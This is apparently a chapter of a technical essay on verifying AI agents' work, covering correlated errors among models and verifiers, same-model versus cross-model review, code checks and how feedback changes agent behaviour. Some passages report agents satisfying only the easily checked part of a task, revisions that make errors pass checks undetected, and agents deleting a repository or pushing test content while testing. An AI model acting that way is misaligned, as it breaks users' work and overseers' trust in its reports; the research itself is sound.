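Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and every shared fault in the early analysis involved students from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases at limited precision. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

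The finding was contested. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* complains that some proponents of N-version programming described the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it fails, and they noted that the result came from one small program.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Write θ(x) for the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Pick two programmers at random. On any particular input their programs fail independently, each with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

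P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The independence formula is right only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins and two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% the formula gives.

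The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and 10% of programmers fail on the hardest inputs. Under that distribution, a majority vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if programs failed independently. If most programmers fail on some input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

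Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen copy of the verifier misses a given error. Then m copies all miss it with probability θ^m, and averaging θ^m over errors gives the overall miss rate. The common-cause formula is the special case where θ is 1 for a share c of errors and β for the rest. Real errors probably have more than two levels of difficulty, so the formula fitted to three copies does not reliably predict the miss rate of ten.

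Both arguments apply even if the programmers have only the problem in common, so a verifier from another developer isn't automatically independent either. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the launch-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five coding harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with a predicted 115.

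Changing the model or the language often did not change which cases failed. Among pairs of failing programs from different harnesses, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same cases. In the most common fault, many agents drew the circle through three points, although the task needed the smallest circle containing them, and the two can differ.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. However, nearly a third of the groups failed on some cases. Almost all of these groups failed about as often as the single programs that contained the common fault, because at least two of their three members had it. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the shared ones, as the common-cause formula would predict.

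### How often models make the same mistake

A verifier that solves a problem itself and compares answers accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the relevant measurement is how often two models agree when both are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose at random. Among 349 models on another, whose questions had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

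Models from the same company agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more after the researchers accounted for other features. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So a stronger verifier may make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common with a strong agent.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models, counting an answer as correct if it matched the grader's own. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

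Different models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Studies of generated code measure more directly how much redundancy helps. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs from 12 models for 224 problems, after removing problems that were nearly always or almost never solved. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. A single remaining program was fully correct 88% of the time, while a vote among three was correct 90% of the time and a vote among five 91%. The gains from voting among three and five programs were 43% and 44% of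 what they would have been if failures were independent. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, these shares were 27% and 24%.

Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the instructions made little difference. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in some cases and unconventional solutions in others, and the programs still failed on the same tests. This result is about writing code, but it suggests that giving three copies of a verifier differently worded instructions is a weak substitute for using a different model.

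*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more hopeful results from having models judge whether agents' work met written requirements. The average overlap between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 was 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some models were strict and others lenient, so they often erred in opposite directions.

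Low overlap does not show that two verifiers are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either verifier, two independent verifiers that are each wrong 30% of the time would have an overlap of only about 18%. The overlap also combines misses with false alarms, while the common-cause formula uses only misses. The comparison does show that leading models from different developers are far from interchangeable as verifiers, which is useful to a builder who wants a second opinion.

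### Shared knowledge and shared context

A verifier can repeat an agent's mistake because they share weights and therefore the same gap in knowledge. It can also repeat the mistake because it reads the agent's context, including the reasoning that led to the error. The harness can remove the shared context by starting a fresh session for the verifier, but the knowledge gap remains.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, isolated the effect of shared weights. Six open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six. Each model judged in a fresh context, without being told which model had written the answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

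A verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. If a verifier accepted half of other models' wrong answers, these ratios would mean it accepted about 70% to 90% of its own. A miss rate measured on other models' errors can therefore be far too low for the verifier's own errors.

Jin and colleagues then hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer was either the same or compatible with the same mistake. The models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and questions about medical images are hard for them. The pattern may be weaker for leading models on other tasks, but it shows that a fresh context alone does not make a copy of the model independent.

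Context also has an effect when the model does not lack knowledge. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own reasoning on arithmetic and logic tasks, then instructed the model to audit its work. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a user message, a tool output, or an entry in the system's memory. The audit instruction was always the same, so only the apparent source of the claim changed.

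The models named and rejected the wrong claim much more often when it seemed to come from outside their own reasoning. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one new label raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points in the best condition. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the wrong claims in its own reasoning but flagged 87% of them when they appeared in memory. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim seemed to come from the user.

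Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested whether that explained the result. In one model, repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Putting the claim in brackets or other neutral markers raised the rate from 17% to as much as 40%, and labelling the claim as memory raised it to 70%. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might be wrong never raised the rate above 23%. The label therefore seems to have an effect beyond drawing attention to the claim.

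The models could recognise the error, so this experiment tests the effect of context, not whether relabelling reveals errors that a model would believe in any context. Chen and colleagues also selected tasks on which the model had failed to correct the claim, which makes the gains larger than they would be in ordinary use, and each combination had only 30 tasks. Relabelling led the models to flag more errors but made no significant difference to their final answers, because they often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, flagged every error under every label, so some models may not need relabelling.

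An ordinary review in a fresh session gives a smaller benefit. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. On a 100-point scale that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, reviews by the same model scored 28.6 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the session that had produced the work, a difference that is not statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7, significantly less than a review in a fresh one. A new session is the better choice when a harness reuses the same model, but it shouldn't count as a new inspector.

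### What a copy can do with better evidence

A verifier that only rereads an answer depends heavily on the model's existing assumptions. A copy of the model with tools can open the source files, recompute a total or look up a date, and the result may contradict the assumption that led to the error.

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested same-model verifiers on long office tasks such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted every task ten times, and a copy of the same model then checked the ten results without an answer key. One verifier session examined claims on which the attempts differed, another looked for evidence against claims on which they all agreed, and a third weighed the findings.

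Agreement between the attempts was a poor sign of correctness. On one set of tasks for bankers, lawyers and consultants, 34% of the values that all ten Claude attempts agreed on were wrong. Voting cannot catch these common-cause misses, because every attempt gave the same wrong value. When the attempts disagreed, at least one gave the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

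Checking the evidence did better than voting. Selecting among the ten attempts raised the average score over a single attempt by 4.4 points for Gemini and 4.1 for Claude. When the verifier could also revise the selected result, the gains were 6.2 and 6.4 points. A verifier with the same tools but without the separate sessions or the written list of common failures produced only about half the gain from selection.

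This kind of verification takes a lot of computing. The experiment's roughly 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or about $4 each, so ten attempts at one task cost about $40 before any checking. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of checking from that of having ten attempts to choose from, so one should not expect the same gain from a harness that checks a single attempt.

Jin and colleagues also tested a narrower check, which turned the disagreement between an accepted answer and the model's second attempt into a small visual question, such as what is present at a certain place in the image. A fresh session of the model answered the question without seeing either candidate, and a fixed rule decided whether the observation supported the accepted answer. This caught only 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, and it overturned 12.1% of the correct ones. The method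 therefore lowers the miss rate but causes more false alarms.

### Checks run by code

A program that runs a test or recomputes a sum does not rely on the model's judgment. It can still miss errors, but which ones it misses depends on the scope of its check, not on the model's judgment.

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a check for mathematical reasoning that needs no call to a language model. As a model writes a solution, ordinary software extracts each completed equation and evaluates both sides numerically. If the values differ, the harness deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a note with the two values, and lets the model continue. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

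On 2,700 problems, this raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and used 6% to 7% more text. The gains came entirely from answers in which the software had flagged a step, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points.

The check examines each equation by itself, so it cannot detect that the model misread the question, chose a hopeless strategy or calculated correctly from a false premise. It also misses errors written in words. A copy of the model may miss these errors too, so a code check can leave part of the common-cause share untouched.

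The advantage can also disappear if the agent's model writes the check. *VerifierBench* (2026) used 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test cases to evaluate programs that models wrote to verify agents' work. In some of the cases examined closely, the programs imposed requirements that the task did not contain. The models had tested their programs, but they either used only solutions that met the extra requirements or did not confirm that any valid solution passed. Such a program runs without error or further judgment, but it still applies the model's misunderstanding of the task. A test suite that existed before the agent started, or that a person has reviewed, gives better protection.

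### A second copy or a different verifier

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model, using 150 errors planted in material that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Pairs of reviews by the same model also had more findings in common (52% for Claude) than pairs by different models (37% to 46%).

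Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors, and the mixed pair's lead of about four points was not significant. The mixed pair was also far from independent, missing 65 errors when two independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have missed about 54. Song adds that the Claude reviews varied a lot from one run to the next, and that software matched the reported findings to the planted errors without a human audit. Claude had also planted the errors in separate sessions, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes unintentionally.

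The common-cause formula extends to two verifiers that share only some of their blind spots. Suppose each is blind to a share c of errors and misses the others with probability β, and a share s of all errors is invisible to both. Then

P(both miss) = s + 2(c − s)β + (1 − 2c + s)β²

For c = 0.1 and β = 0.2, this gives 13.6% if the blind spots are identical (s = 0.1), 10.4% if half are shared (s = 0.05) and 7.8% if they are unrelated (s = 0.01). The table below applies these figures to the ten-step run with all checks at the end. A check by a model costs 2. The code check is treated as free, always catches one half of the errors and never the other, and has blind spots unrelated to the model's.

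| Checks at step 10 | Errors that all checks miss | Delivered results that are wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 28.0% | 15.8% | 16.9 |
| Two copies | 13.6% | 8.4% | 21.4 |
| Three copies | 10.7% | 6.7% | 24.9 |
| One copy and a different model, half of blind spots shared | 10.4% | 6.5% | 21.9 |
| One copy and a code check | 14.0% | 8.6% | 18.3 |

Two different verifiers deliver slightly fewer wrong results than three copies and cost 3 less. Adding the code check works almost as well as adding a second copy and costs much less, although the code check misses half of the errors when used alone. If every error the model cannot detect is also outside the code's scope, the combination misses 18% instead of 14%, but it may still be the better choice because it costs so little.

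A different verifier can be a better second check than another copy of the first, even if it misses considerably more errors on its own. If it shares half of the first verifier's blind spots, it beats the copy as long as it misses fewer than about 41% of errors when used alone, compared with 28% for the copy. If it shares all of them, any additional weakness makes it worse than the copy. The builder therefore needs to know which of the agent's errors both verifiers miss, and can't learn this from their separate accuracy scores.

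A third copy helps little unless mistakes are very damaging. In the ten-step run, adding a second copy to the first is worthwhile if a wrong result does more than about 61 in damage, and adding a third is worthwhile only above about 212. Multiplying miss rates would put the threshold for the third copy at 116, so a builder who relied on that figure could add the copy when the damage is too low to justify it.

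### Where the different check belongs

Checking more often does not help with errors that the verifier cannot detect. Suppose that one error in ten is undetectable and that the verifier catches all the others. Each step then produces correct work with probability 0.95 and an undetectable error with probability 0.005, so its work passes with probability 0.955. Over ten steps, 5.1% of delivered results are wrong, whether the harness checks once, twice or after every step. The best plan still has checks after steps 5 and 10, but its cost falls from 18.1 to 17.6 because the verifier rejects slightly less work.

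The builder can therefore keep the spacing from the factory recursion for the same-model check and add a different verifier at the end, or before any action that the agent can't undo. That verifier covers the errors from all earlier steps that the same-model check can't detect, so running it earlier as well is worthwhile only if it takes few resources or if early errors do damage before the later check.

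When the different verifier rejects a run, it should also examine the copy saved at step 5 before the harness resumes from it. Only the verifier with the blind spot has approved that copy. The copy contains an invisible error in 2.6% of runs, which is about half of the runs that the different verifier should reject. Without this second check, the agent may redo the second half of the work on top of the error that caused the rejection, and the verifier that approved the copy will probably approve it again.

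## Checks whose feedback changes what the agent does next

A factory inspector who measures a part does not affect the machine that drills it next, but a check on an agent may change every later step. The check usually produces a message, such as a failed test or a reviewer's objection, and the harness adds that message to the text the model reads before its next step.

After a check, the agent may repair an error that the check found, or break correct work in response to a false alarm. It may become generally more or less careful, even if the check found nothing. It may also start working towards whatever the check examines instead of the task. The factory recursion allows only for rework, and assumes that the agent redoes the steps with the same error rates as before.

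### What one check gains and loses

Suppose an agent's work is right with probability q. A check detects wrong work with probability d (one minus the miss rate), and the agent then repairs it with probability h. The check also rejects right work with probability f, the false-alarm rate, and the agent then breaks it with probability b. One check followed by one revision changes the success rate by

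gain = (1 − q)dh − qfb

With d = 0.6, h = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the check raises the success rate by 3.6 percentage points when q is 0.8 and lowers it by 1.35 points when q is 0.95. The gain is zero at q = dh/(dh + fb), which is about 0.91 here. When the agent is better, the check has fewer errors to find and more correct work to spoil, so a check that helps a weak agent can harm a strong one.

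The harness could instead discard the rejected work and restart from a saved copy, without showing the agent the feedback. If the new attempt is right with the same probability q, the gain is

q(1 − q)(d − f)

This is positive whenever the check rejects wrong work more often than right work, however good the agent is.

| Chance that the work is right before the check | Rejections that are false alarms | Change if the agent revises | Change if the harness restarts |
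|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | +10.2 points | +12.0 points |
| 80% | 40% | +3.6 points | +8.0 points |
| 91% | 63% | 0 | +4.1 points |
| 95% | 76% | −1.35 points | +2.4 points |

In this example, restarting succeeds more often when q is above about 0.53. But it repeats all the work since the last copy, and on a hard task, where a new attempt will probably fail too, specific feedback may be the only thing that helps.

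Checking the same finished work several times, with a revision after each check, forms a two-state chain like the one for self-repair. In each round, wrong work becomes right with probability dh and right work becomes wrong with probability fb. Repeated checking therefore moves the success rate towards the break-even point of 0.91 from either side and cannot raise it above that point. The ten-step run ends in correct work 59.9% of the time without checks, 70% after one round, 77% after two and 87% after five. In the same run, a check with feedback after step 1 does more harm than good, because the work is already 95% likely to be right. After step 2 the figure is 90%, just below the break-even point, and the check has a very small benefit.

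### How agents react to being told they are wrong

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured repair by agents that received no test results. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 real software projects. Ten agents worked through the chains, starting a new conversation for each request and building on the code from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every request. On average, the agents finished 51% of chains with every test passing.

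After each failed request, the researchers then told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The average rose to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. With this feedback, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures. When they were told which test had failed, they fixed between a quarter and a half. So h depends on how specific the feedback is, and the 0.5 in the example is at the top of the observed range.

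A repair also benefits later work. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code, but a mistake that the agent had repaired did no further harm. However, the share of chains containing a broken test was 3 to 9 percentage points higher when agents received the message. The harness sent it only after a real failure, so false alarms don't explain the increase. An agent that revises one part of a program can break another part that was correct. The formula for the gain therefore needs a term for this loss whenever the work has several parts.

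When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether a finished implementation was correct, the agents were right only 53% of the time. If a verifier rejects right and wrong work equally often, d equals f and the break-even point becomes h/(h + b). In the example, the break-even point falls from 0.91 to about 0.625, so feedback from such a verifier would lower the success rate of any agent that is right more often than that.

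Bui (2026) measured the breakage rate b in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* by giving five Gemini models mistaken criticism of correct work and counting how often they broke it. On one set of software patches, the rate fell from 28.4% for the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to 8.9% for Gemini 4.0 Argon. On difficult academic questions, it fell from 70.2% to 7.5%. With the other values in the example unchanged, the two rates for patches give break-even points of 0.91 and 0.97. Newer models may therefore tolerate more false alarms, which would partly make up for their having fewer errors to find.

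Telling a model to stand firm is a poor remedy, because it then rejects valid corrections too, and h falls along with b. Bui had the agent record its main claims, its evidence for each and its confidence before it read the criticism. In the patch test, this cut the breakage rate to 0.23% or less for all five models. Making the same record after reading the criticism helped very little. The timing seems to matter because a complaint with no details lowered the agents' confidence in correct and incorrect work equally. The criticism came from users, many of whom gave no failing case, so a false alarm from a test program, with a precise error message, might do more damage.

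Agents don't always act on feedback. *CAST* (2026), which trains small models to criticise a tool-using agent's actions, separates cases where the agent accepts the criticism from cases where it keeps its original action. The best number of revision rounds depended on how the agent responded. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that an agent could do worse with a tool that keeps returning misleading results than with no tool at all. Filtering out the bad results helped only as far as the agent could do the task without the tool. In one condition, the filter rejected nearly all the bad results, but the improvement was still limited.

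### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete comparison of feedback designs. It compares 17 designs on seven coding models: two Qwen models from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek, and one each from Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax. Each model made three attempts at each of about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 reported problems in real software from SWE-bench Verified. Without any added checks, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

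The designs fall into four groups according to when the harness intervenes and who does the checking. In the first three groups, the agent checks its own work. In the fourth, a separate model, called the critic, tests the result in a new context and sends its findings back for one revision. People also compared the results of 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as games, without knowing which design had produced them. Each design's score was the percentage of comparisons it won against the plain agent minus the percentage it lost.

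| Type of check | Designs | Terminal-Bench, change in points | Cost relative to no checks | SWE-bench Verified, change in points | Cost relative to no checks | Visual tasks, wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 | −3.2 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 | −3.2 |
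| Messages when the agent tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 (rejections) | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 (rejections) | +2.7 |
| Review by a separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

Each average comes from roughly 600 runs, so chance alone could move it by two or three points, and the differences between neighbouring designs mean little. The critic's advantage on Terminal-Bench and on visual tasks is more convincing because all four critic designs gained there.

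The reminders made the agents more careful without giving them any information about their work. Without reminders, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their edits with a recognisable check before editing again. When the harness sent a reminder after each edit, a check followed within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose by 3.5 to 5.4 points across the three reminder designs, and the agents wrote 14% to 25% less text. In factory terms, the reminders changed both c(j) and p(j) even though they involved no inspection.

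The effect of reminders after each edit also depended on the apparent sender. When the harness sent them as system messages marked as automatic, scores rose 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.6 on SWE-bench Verified. When they were sent as unmarked user messages, scores rose 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and fell 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified.

In three of the designs, the harness told every agent that tried to finish that an automated check had found the task incomplete. No check had taken place, and agents got this message whether or not their work was right, so d and f both equal 1. On Terminal-Bench, when the false verdict came as a user message, agents worked for a median of 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. When only asked to inspect their changes, they worked for 4 to 6 more steps and changed files in 38% to 66% of runs.

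Even so, the false rejections raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. Since 70.9% of the work there was already right, the formula gives a positive gain only if b is less than 0.41 times h. On average, these agents repaired wrong work more than 2.4 times as often as they broke right work. This estimate treats all tasks alike and ignores differences between models. When the rejections came in a user message, Kimi lost 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench, while Qwen3.7-Max gained 9.5. The extra work also raised costs by half or more, and Zhang and colleagues advise against having agents recheck themselves at the end.

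Two of their case studies show how checking can damage the work. In both, the agent had to set up a server that publishes a website from two branches of a code repository. Qwen3.7-Max, which was told at the start to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test, and with it the script that published the site. It tried to rebuild the set-up, but the result failed. In the other case, the harness asked Kimi to check again after it reported that it had verified everything. Kimi then pushed test content to both branches, left it there and failed. The plain agents passed this task, but in separate runs, so the comparison doesn't prove that either failed run would have succeeded without the extra checking. But the damage clearly happened because both agents ran their tests on the set-up they had to deliver. A harness can prevent this by running checks on a copy.

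The critic had access to the same files as the agent but was told not to change them. It often gave the agent a concrete failing case. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 had written a search pattern for dates in a log and declared the work finished after its own tests passed. The critic tried a line where the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent fixed the pattern after several attempts and passed. On another task, GLM-5.2's critic correctly reported that some clean-up code did not finish, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing it. That run counts towards d but not towards h.

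More rounds of review raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench with diminishing returns, from 62.7% with one round to 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%. Four critics working separately, whose objections the harness combined into one message, reached 65.8% at $0.62 per run, compared with $0.77 for four rounds. The critics cost about $0.14 in both cases, so the difference came from the agent's repeated revisions. The factory model's price v for a check leaves out the cost of these revisions, which can exceed the price of the check.

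The two Qwen agents benefited from feedback even though the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a related model that may overlook the same errors. Averaged over the four critic designs, they gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 5.7 and 6.5 for the other five models. The experiment can't show whether using a related critic reduced the benefit, because the Qwen agents never had a critic from another family for comparison. Qwen3.7-Max also gained up to 14.3 points from simple reminders, so it may respond well to any prompt to look again.

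### When passing becomes the goal

An agent learns something about what a check examines from the feedback it gets. In a case study by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi had to remove layout warnings from a document by replacing words with synonyms from a permitted list. It confirmed that the document compiled without warnings, but some of its substitutions were not on the list, and the run failed. Kimi had satisfied the part of the task that was easy to check, and nothing suggests that it meant to cheat.

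Repeated rejections can systematically turn detected errors into undetected ones. Suppose each revision repairs a detected error with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.1 changes the work so that the check no longer detects the error. Otherwise the error stays detectable. A harness that sends work back until the check passes will eventually approve everything, but one in six detected errors (0.1 out of 0.6) will remain. More rounds can't remove these errors, and the pass rate doesn't reveal them. In the factory model, rework does not change the inspector's miss rate m.

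More specific feedback probably increases both real repairs and changes that pass the check without fixing the fault. Naming the failing test helped the agents in the study by Cuadron and Gupta, but the same tests judged the repairs, so a change that only satisfied the test would have counted as a repair. It is safest to base the final decision on a check that has never given the agent feedback.

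### When the immediate payoff is enough

At every step, a harness could compare the price of each check with its immediate benefit and choose the best option. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) proves that this rule is optimal under certain conditions. In the paper's model, the harness chooses among no check, a cheap test, an independent reviewer and a more expensive robust check. The tool that runs the cheap test sometimes degrades without notice, and the test then catches fewer errors. The harness receives only a noisy signal of the degradation and uses it to calculate π, the probability that the tool has degraded.

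Write v(y) for the price of option y, D for the damage from wrong work, ε for the probability of a new error at this step and μ for the probability that the incoming work was already wrong. Option y catches an incoming error with probability d(y, π). The expected cost of the step is

c(π, y) = v(y) + D × [ ε + (1 − ε) × (1 − d(y, π)) × μ ]

(In the full model, ε may also depend on whether the tool has degraded.) The lowest expected cost from this step onwards, with later costs discounted by a factor γ, is

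V(π) = min over y of { c(π, y) + γ × average of V(π′) }

where π′ is the updated probability after the next signal. The proof turns on the second term. If the choice of check affects neither the tool's condition nor the signals, then π′ doesn't depend on y, and the second term adds the same amount to every option. It can't change which option is cheapest, so the harness can ignore the future and minimise c(π, y).

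Under these conditions, if ε is the same whichever condition the tool is in, the best policy is to use the test that takes fewer resources while π is low, then switch once to a fixed alternative, which may be no check at all. In one example the switch came at π = 0.345. When the error rates differed, 9 of 500 randomly chosen cases needed a more complicated policy. In a simulation, adapting to the signal lowered the share of wrong work from 18.3% to 13.7% with the same resources used for checks. These tests confirm the algebra but are not evidence about real agents, because the simulated data came from the model itself.

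Anand and Singh point out that the proof fails if a check changes future errors, which happens even in a factory. Their μ is fixed, but in an agent run each step's output is the next step's input, so catching an error now lowers μ later. In the ten-step run, the check after step 5 costs 2 immediately and its only benefit is the work it saves in steps 6 to 10, so a harness that counted only immediate benefits would never run it.

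The factory recursion handles this by keeping track of the last passed check, which is enough as long as inspection changes only what the factory knows about the item and whether it needs rework. For agents, the calculation must also keep track of what the feedback has done to the agent. Let x describe the whole situation, including the condition of the work and, for example, the number of objections in the agent's context. Then

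V(x) = min over y of { c(x, y) + sum over x′ of P(x′ | x, y) × V(x′) }

This is a Markov decision process in which the probability P of reaching the next situation x′ depends on the check chosen. The harness can't directly observe whether the work is right, so it must replace that part of x with a probability, as it does for imperfect inspectors. The calculation can now include both the correct work that a check's false alarm would later spoil and the benefit of making the agent more careful.

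Often the agent's condition needs only two values. Suppose that in the ten-step run the step error is 5% until the first check and then changes for the rest of the run, whatever the check found. The recursion keeps two sets of costs, one for each condition, and gives these results:

| Step error after the first check | Best plan | Expected cost | Cost of the factory plan (5 and 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
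| 3% | Checks after steps 4 and 10 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| 5% (no change) | Checks after steps 5 and 10 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 8% | Checks after steps 6 and 10 | 19.9 | 20.0 |

A check should come earlier if it makes the agent more careful and later if it distracts the agent. But the factory plan is nearly as good as this adjusted one in every row, so a modest change in care affects the cost of the run far more than it affects where the checks should go. It matters more whether the agent breaks correct work after a false alarm, because that can make the check itself harmful.

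The extra probabilities are fairly easy to measure, since the harness decides when to check. A builder can run checks at randomly chosen steps and compare the agent's error rates after a pass, a justified rejection, a false alarm and no check. If the harness instead tends to check when the work already looks doubtful, the comparison would be misleading.

### Corrections that arrive late

If the agent keeps working while a slow verifier examines its earlier output, the feedback concerns a version of the work that may no longer exist. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models this as a group of agents who hold numerical beliefs and gradually move towards one another, while a verifier pushes them towards the truth. The verifier's push depends on the error several rounds ago. In the simplest case, where nothing else affects the error x, it changes as

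x(t+1) = x(t) − β × x(t − δ)

where β is the strength of the correction and δ its delay in rounds. With no delay and β = 1, one correction removes the whole error. With a delay of two rounds and an initial error of 1, the same correction produces errors of 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 in the following rounds. The verifier keeps correcting an error that has already gone, and the swings grow without limit.

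The error dies out only if the correction strength β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), where δ is the verifier's delay in rounds. This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two and 0.285 with five, so a slower verifier must make weaker corrections. When the agents' messages to one another are as slow as the verifier, the limit applies to the combined strength of the correction and the agents' influence on one another.

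The evidence that real agents behave like this is weak. In one experiment, Itkin had six models estimate numbers while outside code calculated the delayed correction and the prompt told them to follow it. Estimates varied more with the longer delay, clearly in five of the six models. But the experiment used only eight questions and imposed the rule it was meant to test.

A larger experiment used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier, with either no delay or a delay of five rounds. Agents often declined to answer, which left many rounds with no answer to score. Depending on how one fills these gaps, the delay could have made errors more or less variable. The only clear difference was that, on one of the two sets of questions, agents declined to answer 1.2 percentage points less often with the five-round delay.

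The model also doesn't match most agent work. A late correction can push a number from too high to too low, but it can't overshoot on a file path, which is either right or wrong. Itkin shows that if an error can't be negative and nothing keeps adding to it, it shrinks to zero whatever the delay. Harness builders should still label each message with the step it refers to, so the agent can first check whether the problem still exists. The formula doesn't yet give them a reliable limit on how strong the feedback should be.

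### Adjusting a stable process

Feedback can make results worse even when it is accurate and immediate. The statistician and quality-management teacher W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. A marble dropped through the funnel towards a target lands a little off, at random. The operator can leave the funnel alone or move it after every drop to compensate for the last miss. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) reports that Deming credited the demonstration to Lloyd Nelson and wanted to show "the unbelievable losses from over adjustment".

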